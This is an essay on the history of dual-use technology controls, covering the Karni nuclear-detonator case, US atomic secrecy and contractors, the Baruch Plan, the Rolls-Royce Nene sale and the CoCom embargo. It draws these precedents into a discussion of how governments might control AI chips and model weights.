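# Controlling dual-use technology: nuclear, aerospace and defence-industry precedents for AI

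## What dual-use controls are and how past cases can inform AI

Dual-use technology means goods, software or knowledge with both civil and military uses. Uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, and a fast computer can forecast the weather or help to design a warhead. Since 1942 governments, especially that of the United States, have tried to keep such technology from rivals while private firms went on building, selling and sharing it. They have used secrecy laws, embargoes, export licences and inspections, and the results have varied widely between technologies. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now one of the technologies they are trying to control, and much of the argument over how to do so depends on what happened in the earlier cases.

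Legal definitions of "dual-use" differ slightly. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title defines an item as dual-use if it has civilian applications as well as applications in war, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or law enforcement. The European Union's definition covers items with both civil and military purposes, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the dual-use controls. The State Department licenses arms, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Energy Department license reactor equipment and nuclear technology.

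### What a government can control

A government that wants to keep a technology from a rival can try to control materials, machines, know-how, people and services. Materials and machines are the easiest to picture because customs officers can inspect them. The Bureau of Industry and Security divides every category of its control list, from computers to aerospace, into the same five groups: finished equipment, equipment for testing and producing it, materials, software, and technology.

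Congress defined "technology" narrowly, as the information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, whether or not anyone has written it down. A blueprint counts, and so does an engineer's spoken explanation of why a batch of parts cracked. Know-how, the practical knowledge needed to design and manufacture a product, is often conveyed in speech.

Controls on people and services cover help that involves no controlled goods. US citizens and companies may not support foreign weapons-proliferation projects, even if the technology is public, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR*. The EAR, or Export Administration Regulations, are the US rules for dual-use trade. Support can mean contracting, financing or freight forwarding. The European Union also requires permission for brokering and technical assistance in certain cases, such as work on nuclear, chemical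 or biological weapons.

The American rules deliberately leave a large gap by excluding most published information, fundamental research results and the contents of open patents, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets out. A firm may need a licence to send an unpublished manufacturing process to a foreign customer, but it needs none to discuss a process that is already in print.

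### How the rules apply to one small switch

A triggered spark gap is a high-speed electrical switch. Hospitals use it in lithotripters, machines that break up kidney stones, but it can also detonate a nuclear weapon. In 2003 Asher Karni, an Israeli trader living in Cape Town, set out to supply a customer in Pakistan with 200 spark gaps made by Perkin Elmer of Salem, Massachusetts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Pakistani Businessman Indicted for Trafficking in Nuclear Detonators and Testing Equipment* (2005) gives the prosecutors' account of the case.

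An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item abroad. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it, what they will use it for and what other activities the recipient is involved in. For an item on the control list, the exporter looks up the reason for control on a chart of countries. If there is a cross beside the destination, the export needs a licence unless an exception applies. Spark gaps, for example, needed a licence for Pakistan but not for South Africa, Frontline World reported.

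End-use conditions concern the purpose of a sale. When Karni first asked for a price, Perkin Elmer's French sales representative told him to certify that the switches would stay in South Africa and would serve no nuclear purpose. The representative also told him that the order needed a US licence, which does not quite match the ordinary rule for South Africa. Licences often carry such conditions. A broader end-use control applies even to goods that are not on any list, so an ordinary component needs a licence if it is bound for a forbidden use, such as a nuclear weapon programme.

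US controls also apply to goods after they have left the country. A shipment from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and it can need a US licence just like a direct sale. Karni set out to evade this rule. The first 66 switches went from the United States to Cape Town and then through the United Arab Emirates to Pakistan, with no licence for Pakistan. If he had obtained a licence to supply a South African hospital and then sent the switches to Pakistan, the offence would have been diversion, the movement of a licensed item to a user or purpose that the licence forbids. US rules also cover some foreign-made goods. They generally apply when controlled American content exceeds 25 per cent of a product's value, or 10 per cent for the most restricted destinations, and they can also cover goods that a foreign factory makes with American technology.

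A deemed export is the sharing of controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States. The law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in Salem, Massachusetts, had explained a controlled process for making spark gaps to a visiting Pakistani colleague, the conversation would have counted as an export to Pakistan. Letting the visitor inspect equipment that reveals the process would also count. The rule exempts permanent residents of the United States. A similar rule applies abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* gives the example of a firm in country A that shares American technology with an employee from country B. The firm must obtain any licence it would need to send the technology to country B.

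The certificate made the purchase harder, but stopping it took a tip and a cooperative manufacturer. Karni at first declined to pursue the order because of the certificate. According to the prosecutors, his customer persuaded him, and he turned to a broker in New Jersey. An anonymous informant then alerted federal agents, who had Perkin Elmer disable the switches before they shipped. Karni pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to three years in prison, as the Mail & Guardian's *SA businessman jailed in US on nuclear suspicions* (2005) reported.

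### Why AI researchers look to precedents

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations at once, and developers link thousands of these chips together in data centres. A trained model is a program produced by using the chips to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, to fit a mass of data. The weights fit in a file, and anyone with the file and suitable chips can run the model without paying to train it. The US government has restricted exports of the most powerful chips since 2022 and has more recently turned to models.

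That is a short record for judging what works, so people look to technologies with longer ones. In 2023, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed an international body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites. Others want a government programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or a shared laboratory like CERN, the European physics centre.

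The nuclear comparison is common enough to have a scholarly literature of its own. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history or theory to draw lessons for AI, and sorted them into four problem areas:

- The early years of a transformative technology. Toby Ord, a philosopher, noted how thoroughly Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, and concluded that even wartime secrecy would leave an AI project's rivals close behind.
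- Security and strategy between rival states. These works deal with deterrence, technology races and limits on scarce inputs, with advanced chips in the place of uranium.
- International institutions and agreements. The IAEA is the favourite model, though most of the analyses stress how much harder it is to monitor software than nuclear material.
- Safety regulation at home. This is a newer and more hopeful group, which draws on the oversight of nuclear power stations, on operators' liability for accidents and on incident reporting.

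Critics can point to real differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device, whereas AI has uses across the economy. Private companies lead AI development, the technology changes quickly, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the analogy is still useful in three ways. First, it provides concepts. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapted nuclear deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power holds back from a bid for dominance because the others could sabotage it. Second, it provides warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Third, it widens the range of policies that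 people will discuss, because statesmen once seriously considered schemes that now sound extreme.

The argument is most convincing for the warnings. If a nuclear policy succeeded because uranium is scarce and detectable, the difference between uranium and a file of model weights is useful to study because it explains why the same policy would fail for AI. The third use is weaker, since serious consideration of a plan in 1946 is no evidence that it would have worked. The sample is also skewed, because Hatz left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, and so surveyed mostly people who already found the comparison worthwhile. Several of them concede that there is only one nuclear history to learn from and that it cannot be rerun.

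There is good reason to compare AI with airliners and commercial computers as well as nuclear weapons. A standard objection to the nuclear comparison is that the state led in atomic energy while companies lead in AI, but this applies much less to airliners and commercial computers. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares nuclear technology with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and rates each on four characteristics that affect how well governments can control it.

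| Technology | Security or safety risks | Dual use | High barriers to developing it | Controllable physical assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Decreasing over time | Yes |
| Encryption products | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering (policies of about 1975) | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Vermeer used these ratings to identify when different governance models would suit AI. Nuclear-style international control would suit AI that threatens broad harm, takes large resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that can be monitored. Governments would also have to agree on the danger, and Vermeer doubts that such an agreement would hold if the risks were speculative or ambiguous. AI that poses minimal risks would suit the internet's model, in which the state funds early research and then leaves standards largely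 to private bodies.

AI that is both dangerous and cheap to develop is a difficult case, for which Vermeer prefers the example of genetic engineering. Scientists in that field paused some of their own experiments in the 1970s and then agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar, California. Encryption is a cautionary example because American officials tried to restrict the export of software that was already spreading and that businesses needed. Vermeer warns against any AI policy that relies heavily on stopping the distribution of software or model weights.

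A precedent may fit one stage of an AI model's life but mislead at a later one. Training a leading model takes a data centre full of specialised chips, which resembles the nuclear case. Once the developer publishes the weights, or a thief copies them, the model has much more in common with encryption.

### Five questions for every case

The licensing rules and the conditions under which a past case can inform AI suggest five questions to ask about each technology.

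1. Is there a scarce physical input? Inspectors can count objects and customs officers can seize them. Vermeer observes that efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons came to concentrate on fissile material, weapons tests and delivery systems, because a lost secret stays lost and a determined state can rediscover it anyway.

2. Does the knowledge travel in people and factories, or in files? Know-how that lives in a workforce moves slowly, through training, visits and joint production, and each of these gives a licensing officer something to refuse. A file crosses a border in minutes, and nobody can call back the copies.

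3. Who is the main customer? A government that buys most of an industry's output can write secrecy and security into its contracts. Where most buyers are civilian, every refused licence costs the exporter a sale and perhaps the money for its next product. Congress acknowledged the problem when it required continuing evaluation of what export controls do to American competitiveness.

4. Do all suppliers agree? If another country will sell the same item, a refusal hurts the exporter and hardly touches the rival. Congress wrote into the U.S. Code that multilateral controls are the most effective. An earlier law was stricter: under a 1988 amendment, which the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) describes, the United States could maintain national-security controls on its own only over items with no foreign source. Agreement is hard to reach, however, and the Congressional Research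 Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* notes that some policymakers would now rather work with smaller groups of like-minded states.

5. Can the rival absorb what it gets? Absorption is a recipient's ability to master a technology, spread it and improve it. A finished spark gap will fire, but it teaches its buyer little about how to make the next one. A country with experienced engineers and capable suppliers may build an industry from a few samples and a licence agreement, while a country without them can own the whole factory and still depend on the seller for spare parts.

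## The atomic monopoly and the contractors who ran it, 1942–1957

An atomic bomb needs fissile material, whose atoms can split in a fast chain reaction. During the Second World War the United States made two kinds. Workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, and reactors at Hanford, Washington, turned uranium into plutonium. Both processes needed enormous factories. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the army programme that built the bomb, the army had spent about $2.2 billion on plants, new towns and university research by the end of the war. The army hired industrial companies to run the factories under contracts that gave them almost no ownership.

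### DuPont's one-dollar contract

General Leslie Groves, who took charge of the programme in September 1942, wanted DuPont to make the plutonium. DuPont was a chemical and explosives company that designed and built its own plants. Its executives hesitated because nobody had yet run a nuclear reactor, and they sent engineers to spend a week reviewing the research at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory. Although DuPont told Groves in November that regular production in 1945 was possible but unlikely, it took the job.

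According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, the government paid all the company's costs plus a fixed fee of one dollar. Critics had called DuPont a "merchant of death" after the First World War, and its leaders feared being accused of war profiteering again. The government received all patents from the project and promised to cover any losses or liabilities. DuPont insisted on complete control of the plutonium work, so the Chicago scientists had to accept a subordinate role. For security, the company put the project in a separate division closed off from its other business. It built the Hanford plants using a construction camp for up to 51,000 people.

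In September 1945 DuPont asked Groves to find another contractor to run Hanford. The Secretary of War pleaded with DuPont's president to keep the company there, but he declined. The government owned Hanford but could not make DuPont run it. General Electric took over in September 1946. Its contract also covered a reactor laboratory in Schenectady, New York, according to Physics Today's *Plutonium Production* (1951).

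DuPont returned in 1950, when the government wanted new reactors on the Savannah River in South Carolina. The company was in a strong position to bargain, and it demanded full responsibility for design, construction and at least the first period of operation. It also demanded a letter from President Harry Truman confirming that the project mattered to national security. It again charged a dollar and gave up its patents, according to Time's *How to Make a Buck*. DuPont ran the Savannah River plant until 1989.

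### Who owned what in a contractor-operated plant

After the war Congress moved the programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and wrote much of the wartime arrangement, usually called "government-owned, contractor-operated", into law. Union Carbide, for example, ran the government's uranium plant at Oak Ridge. The company's staff pumped uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter uranium-235 passes through slightly faster, and repeated the step until they had enriched the uranium.

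The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made it a crime for anyone except the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission to own a facility for producing fissile material, apart from research facilities too small to yield a bomb's worth in a reasonable time. All fissile material in the country became the Commission's property, with compensation for any previous owner, and nobody could export it or take part in producing it abroad. The Act also abolished patents on inventions useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons, and required inventors to report such inventions to the Commission.

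The government reimbursed most operators of large plants for their costs and sometimes paid them a fixed fee, because nobody could estimate the cost of such new work well enough to bid for it. The Commission banned fees set as a percentage of costs, which would have rewarded companies for spending more. DuPont's fee of one dollar was unusual. Dow Chemical, for example, which ran a plant for fabricating materials, agreed a fee for the year from July 1952 in a contract amendment with the Atomic Energy Commission (1952). Companies that processed raw uranium usually worked on more commercial terms, charging a price per unit that they renegotiated every few months after a government auditor inspected their books.

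Contractors hired their own staff, but the government decided who could see restricted information. Every contractor had to agree in writing to keep each person away from it until the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had investigated that person's character, associations and loyalty, and the Atomic Energy Commission had approved the result. According to the Commission (1951), the FBI investigated about 200,000 people between January 1947 and the end of 1950. The Commission reviewed some 2,300 of them again and cleared about 700. The other 1,600 left before a decision or failed to get clearance.

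Contractors also had to report on their work, allow frequent inspections, follow the Commission's security rules and ask permission before hiring subcontractors. The government carried the risk of accidents. A later Department of Energy review noted that DuPont and the University of Chicago had worked as indemnified agents of the government.

Although the state owned so much, it did not employ the workers. The Commission considered employing them itself several times. In 1947 it feared that a change of management would interrupt production, and for each later project it concluded that an experienced company would be quicker. Under its plans for a second uranium plant, at Paducah, Kentucky, for example, Carbide would design the process, buy the special equipment and then run the plant, using what its staff had learned at Oak Ridge.

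The contracts gave a few companies a considerable advantage. The Commission admitted that contractors were gaining knowledge no outsider could get while secrecy lasted, so it tried to bring in more firms and publish what it safely could. It also hoped that contractors' experience would eventually allow a competitive private industry to replace the monopoly.

### Information that is secret from birth

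State ownership of the factories would have been of limited use if engineers could publish what they learned there, so Congress created Restricted Data. This legal category covers all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, and using that material to generate power. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the line between the two proved too difficult to draw, and news of Soviet spying in early 1946 strengthened the case for strict control.

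Restricted Data is what lawyers and officials call "born classified": it is secret from the moment someone produces it, whereas an official normally has to decide that information is secret. The rule covers even private citizens who have never worked for the government, so in theory an inventor could make a calculation at home and then have no right to keep it. Anyone who disclosed Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States could face life imprisonment or death.

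In practice the government mostly relied on requests to outsiders. In 1950 the Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine agreed and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies stopped private research on gas centrifuges, another way to enrich uranium, after a similar request. The Commission had some leverage over them because they had needed its permits to begin the research. The government had much less leverage over *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned an article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979. It won a preliminary injunction against publication but gave up the case when essentially the same information appeared elsewhere. Quist knows of no other lawsuit over Restricted Data against a private party who refused to comply.

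The 1946 Act also cut off Britain, which had started a concerted bomb project before the United States and then moved its experts to the American one. Congress banned exchanges with other countries even on industrial uses of atomic energy until it was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. Britain continued alone and tested a bomb in October 1952. *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed the President to share some information on reactors and fissile material, but close cooperation on weapons did not resume until 1958. The ban did not stop an ally that already had trained scientists from building the bomb, and the United States went without their help on weapons for about twelve years.

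### The Baruch Plan

Some American officials never expected the monopoly to last. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of the country's wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. They thought excessive secrecy might cause an arms race with the Soviet Union, and suggested a free exchange of scientific information and international inspections. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) trace how such ideas became official policy and then failed.

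A State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal completed the most detailed plan for international control of atomic energy in March 1946. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote much of it. The committee assumed that inspections would be insufficient if states kept their own bomb-making facilities, so it proposed that a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the world's uranium mines and fissile material plants. The Authority would spread these plants across different countries, so that no single country would have them all if the agreement collapsed. States could still run power reactors, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured" to make it useless for weapons. Denaturing fuel in this way is not possible, though experts then believed it was.

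Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch made it tougher by demanding swift punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them, and friendlier to business by leaving mining and refining to private companies. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would keep making bombs for most of the transition and give them up only at the end.

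Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. Every state would renounce atomic weapons, destroy its stock within three months, and punish violations under its own laws. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy. In December 1946 ten members of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

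Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the plan had so many problems that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. One problem was the order of the steps. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium deposits and of its scientific progress, and that the plan called for it to give up both at the start.

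Inspection was an even harder problem. Inspectors thorough enough to rule out a secret Soviet bomb project would also have found the sites that American bombers would need to hit. The two governments might have struggled with this even if they had trusted each other more.

Neither government wanted an agreement very much. Stalin committed himself to building a bomb after August 1945. Baruch and his team preferred no deal to a compromise because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. Baruch also put much effort into the veto, although Acheson and others pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction would be war, whatever the voting rules. Historians know less about Soviet decisions than American ones, so claims about what Moscow might have accepted are uncertain. But Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given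 up a bomb of his own.

### What secrecy bought

The clearest gain from atomic secrecy came before the government imposed any. In 1940 American physicists voluntarily withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Quist suggests that the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

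Secrecy did less to stop the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. The Soviet test surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. Soviet scientists had a good deal of help, some of it from the American government. On 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the army published an official account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Groves supported publication to justify the expense and to show scientists what they could discuss in public. The Soviet secret police had the book translated and printed 30,000 copies. The first edition mentioned an unexpected "poisoning" of the Hanford reactors, in which a by-product of fission absorbs neutrons and shuts down the reaction. Groves removed the passage from the second edition, but Soviet officials compared the two editions and noticed the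 omission.

Spies provided more detailed help. Security officers caught several people passing information during the war, and according to the Department of Energy, officials dismissed them or had them drafted into the army and posted elsewhere. But security officers missed Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, with the British delegation in 1944. The Carnegie Corporation (1995), summarising the work of the historian David Holloway, credits Fuchs with giving the Soviet Union key information on implosion, the method of setting off a bomb by squeezing its core with ordinary explosives. He also supplied a sketch of the bomb with its components and important dimensions. Other spies stayed hidden for much longer. *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (The Moscow Times, 2019) reported that historians had identified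 a fourth spy, the engineer Oscar Seborer, some 70 years after the event.

Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union are fairly close. Gordon Dean, the Commission's chairman, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Holloway's estimate is months or even years. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) cited estimates of about two years for all the spies together. These are informed guesses about how the Soviet programme would have gone without the stolen information. If they are right, perfect security would have delayed the Soviet test until 1950 or 1951.

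The stolen designs could save Soviet scientists from mistakes, but the Soviet Union still had to mine uranium, build reactors and make plutonium. In 1946 its scientists were struggling to build their first experimental reactor and to separate uranium on a large scale. Zaidi and Dafoe cite one historian's estimate that the Soviet programme eventually cost more than the American one. The need for factories and materials therefore explains much of the delay, and more of it than secrecy does.

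Groves had hoped a shortage of uranium would extend the delay. The United States secretly tried to gain control of the world's high-grade deposits, and Groves believed the Soviet Union could not exploit its own poor ore without a revolution in technique. He was wrong about the ore. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard all thought the Soviet Union could find enough uranium to build a bomb fairly quickly, but security rules prevented a proper debate. Truman accepted Groves's view, and one war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956.

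The same rules kept American planners ignorant of their own weapons. In January 1946 a military committee drew up a plan that called for 196 atomic bombs, but the United States had about seven at the end of that year.

Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and four days later Truman ordered the Commission to continue its work on the hydrogen bomb. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) leaves open whether the confession affected that decision, but says with more confidence that the case influenced Truman's next order on the bomb. Fuchs had attended a conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in 1946, so American officials had to assume that the Soviet Union knew of the early work.

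### Private reactors and cleared companies

By 1954 the Soviet Union and Britain both had the bomb, and American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations. Congress replaced the 1946 Act with a new one that let private companies own reactors under licence, although the government still owned the fuel until the 1960s. The new law also let the United States help friendly countries with reactors, as part of President Dwight Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme.

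Restricted Data was still secret from the moment it was created, but the Commission could now release anything that posed no "undue risk" to security. The 1946 Act had allowed it to release only data that would have no adverse effect on security. From 1955, companies could apply for permits to use Restricted Data in their ordinary business, and a new, limited clearance gave their staff access to the less sensitive data.

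Private ownership reopened the question of who would pay for an accident. DuPont had needed no insurance at Hanford because the government bore the risk, but a single disaster could ruin the owner of a private reactor, and insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress required owners of large reactors to buy that cover and promised up to $500 million of public money for damage beyond it. The Act capped total liability for an accident at $560 million and authorised the Commission to indemnify its own contractors. Its supporters and critics both have a fair case. Supporters argued that nobody would build reactors without the Act, and critics have called it a subsidy that leaves victims to bear the cost of the worst accidents.

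Companies that do secret work for the American government also need a facility clearance, an official finding that a company can be trusted with classified information at a particular site. The Defense Department developed this system for its suppliers after the war. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company for work that requires access to secrets. The company then signs a security agreement, obtains personal clearances for its senior managers, appoints someone to supervise security and lets government inspectors check how it stores documents and controls visitors. Employees still need their own clearances and a reason to see each secret.

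The government also examines who owns the company, since a foreign parent could appoint the managers or ask for the documents. The 1954 Act barred reactor licences for any company that the Commission believed to be under foreign ownership, control or domination. The rules for defence contractors became more flexible. If a foreign investor holds a minority stake, a board resolution excluding it from classified matters may be enough. A foreign owner with full control may have to hand its voting rights to American citizens with security clearances, and keep little more than the profits and a say in major decisions such as a sale. In 1993 an executive order combined the agencies' separate systems into the National Industrial Security Program, as mergers were reducing the number of large defence firms.

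The main penalty for a company that breaks these rules is the loss of its classified contracts or its licence. This is a serious threat to a firm that depends on government work, but less so to one with a large civilian business. DuPont, for example, gladly gave up its atomic contract in 1946, although its former Hanford staff could still go to prison for revealing what they knew.

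## The Western embargo on Soviet trade, 1946–1979

The American government could keep atomic technology to itself for a few years because it owned the plants and the material in them. It had less control over jet engines, machine tools and computers, which private companies designed and wanted to sell abroad. Britain had already sold the Soviet Union one of its best jet engines when the United States and its allies began to organise a joint embargo on the communist countries in 1949.

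### The engines in the MiG-15

Rolls-Royce designed and built the first Nene in six months in 1944. It produced 5,000 pounds of thrust, compared with 2,000 for the company's first Derwent engine, according to the Australian War Memorial's *Rolls Royce Nene Jet Engine*. No suitable aircraft could take an engine that large, so Rolls-Royce made a smaller version, the Derwent Mark 5, for Britain's Meteor fighter.

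In the spring of 1946 the Soviet government asked to buy engines and the rights to manufacture them. Clement Attlee's Labour government refused to sell the rights, which it classified as secret that July. It also withheld an export licence for the engines for several months on security grounds, but granted it in the autumn after Soviet pressure. This account comes from A. R. W. Low, a junior supply minister in the Conservative government that followed, speaking in a parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard (1953).

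Attlee approved the sale over the objections of his foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, who exclaimed at one meeting, "How mad we are!" Bevin warned that Soviet copies might appear within three to five years. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, Britain was heavily in debt and had offered Royal Air Force aircraft to any country that could pay. When the Soviets placed their order, they threatened that Britain could lose Soviet timber it badly needed if it refused. The Air Ministry was not worried, because Rolls-Royce was working on more powerful engines and expected to stay several steps ahead of any customer.

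In early September 1946 the Soviet Union agreed to supply 25,000 standards (a timber measure) of softwood at £34 each, as a minister reported in Hansard's *British-Soviet Trade Agreement*. Rolls-Royce received permission to sell the first ten Nene engines in the same month. The timing fits the story of the timber threat, but it does not prove that ministers traded engines for wood. The government's public explanation, given by supply minister John Freeman in Hansard (1948), was that the Nene had come off the secret list in the normal way and that refusing a licence would have gone against general export policy.

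The government permitted the export of 15 more Nenes in March 1947, according to the supply minister G. R. Strauss in Hansard (1948). With 30 Derwents, the total came to 55 engines. The government stopped further exports in March 1948.

Soviet engineers copied both engines without a licence. They drew the Derwent's parts and analysed its materials fairly quickly, but the turbine blades were much harder to copy. Rolls-Royce made them from a nickel-chromium alloy that barely stretched under heat and load. The Soviet substitute could stand the heat but stretched dangerously in use. About 30 per cent of the blades failed inspection, and workers had to adjust up to 40 per cent of the early engines individually. Each engine took 20,000 hours of labour in 1947 and fewer than 5,000 by March 1949.

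The Soviet Union put its copy of the Nene into a new fighter, the MiG-15. It had a prototype by July 1948 and supplied the aircraft to squadrons by October 1949. In 1951 MiG-15s were fighting British and American forces in Korea. They were about 100 miles per hour faster in level flight than the American F-80C, and only the F-86 came close to matching them. General Hoyt Vandenberg of the US Air Force told a secret Senate hearing that the Soviet engine was a marked improvement on the one Britain had sold.

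British politicians argued for years about how much the sale had mattered. George Wigg, a Labour member, opened the 1953 debate by arguing that the Nene was obsolete, that the real secret was the know-how, and that without the sale the Soviet Union might have developed the German jet prototypes it had captured. Low, speaking after him, estimated that the sale had cut Britain's lead in this type of engine from about five years to three. Low was attacking his political opponents, but he answered the point about German technology well, saying that Soviet designers had an airframe ready and chose the Nene because it was better than any engine they had.

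Wigg was right, however, that the Soviet Union had other ways to develop jet engines. In May 1954 it displayed large bombers whose engines had a more efficient design than the Nene and appeared more powerful than Britain's latest. The sale gave the Soviet Union a first-class fighter engine early enough to matter in the Korean War. Withholding the manufacturing rights made copying the engine slow and expensive but did not prevent it.

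The episode also made American officials suspicious of British exports. In the early 1950s Britain wanted to sell foreign airlines the Comet, the first jet airliner, with a newer Rolls-Royce engine called the Avon. Britain offered safeguards: no flights to or over communist territory, maintenance by British technicians on British territory for the first 18 months, and security checks on engine staff overseas. American officials did not trust airlines to put security before profit. But one of their negotiators admitted they were under pressure from the American aircraft industry, which had no jet airliner to sell. British officials also pointed out that the Pentagon planned to supply similar engines to European air forces. The dispute ended in 1954, when Britain grounded the Comet after several aircraft broke up in flight.

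### How CoCom worked

The Export Control Act of 1949 gave the President power to restrict exports in peacetime. To keep its allies from selling the same goods, the United States agreed with them in November 1949 to set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The committee began work on 1 January 1950 and met in Paris. It had seven members at first and fifteen by 1953, including West Germany and Japan. Sweden and Switzerland, which could supply some of the same technology, did not join but cooperated informally and rather unpredictably.

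CoCom had no treaty and probably no written agreement, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for the US Congress. Its members had no legal duty to attend meetings or obey its decisions, and each punished offenders under its own laws. They kept CoCom's work secret because some governments might have had to leave if their parliaments had debated it. West German officials thought that turning CoCom into a formal organisation would probably destroy it.

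American aid held CoCom together in its early years. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. Under the Battle Act of 1951, countries that sold embargoed goods to the communist bloc could lose their aid, but no president ever carried out this threat. The law allowed aid to continue where ending it would harm American security, and presidents could conveniently invoke that exception when the United States had consented in CoCom to an ally's sale. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, and the threat was becoming less effective.

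CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. Members seldom argued about the first two. The industrial list covered dual-use goods and had three levels of control. Members agreed not to sell the most sensitive items without CoCom's permission, to sell others only up to fixed quantities, and to watch how buyers used the rest. The list was officially secret, but anyone could work out most of it from the control list that the American government published. That list marked the items that only the United States controlled, so the unmarked items were the ones CoCom controlled too.

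By one estimate, the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. Members cut it sharply in 1954, after the fighting ended, and it had 149 items in 1976. These counts are only a rough guide to how strict the embargo was, since one item might cover a rare metal and another might cover every computer above a certain speed.

A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item asked its government to request an exception. Representatives considered the requests every week and all had to agree, so any member could block a sale. A government could still go ahead by declaring a national interest, but governments did this only about a dozen times in 30 years. More often, they kept awkward cases away from the committee and settled them privately at a high level, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jump jets to China.

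### The stricter embargo on China

After China entered the Korean War, CoCom members restricted trade with it more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union. They set up a separate body, ChinCom, to run the controls on China and North Korea. Officials called the difference the "China differential". It was hard to justify for long, because the Soviet Union could buy goods barred to China, its ally, and pass them on. Britain and Japan also wanted to sell to the Chinese market. Members abolished the differential in 1957, but the United States kept its own total embargo on China until 1971.

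Gong's *Computers for China* (2025) describes a second differential, which CoCom members introduced at the end of the 1960s to hinder Chinese nuclear weapons work. They simplified the licensing of 42 items for the Soviet Union but not for China. Computers caused the most disagreement. In October 1968 American delegates argued that China should receive no computers that CoCom controlled, because they could help design warheads and aim missiles. Japan had just told the State Department that it would not accept tighter controls. Britain was paying about half the cost of private research on advanced computers and wanted customers for them.

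President Richard Nixon's opening to China in 1971 and 1972 undercut the American position. British engineers obtained American permission to sell China £3.5 million worth of gas turbines containing General Electric parts. CoCom formally abolished ChinCom in January 1972, but the remaining rules were strict enough to spoil Japanese Prime Minister Tanaka Kakuei's hopes of taking computers to China as souvenirs that September. By March 1975 computers were the only item left in the second differential. By the end of the decade the worry had reversed, and West German officials feared that special treatment in China's favour would break up CoCom.

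### What détente let through

Détente, the easing of relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1970s, greatly increased the demand for exceptions. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, not adjusted for inflation. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 study of CoCom and current controls on China, there were thousands of exceptions each year. The Office of Technology Assessment gives lower figures of about 840 to 1,650 approvals a year from 1974 to 1978.

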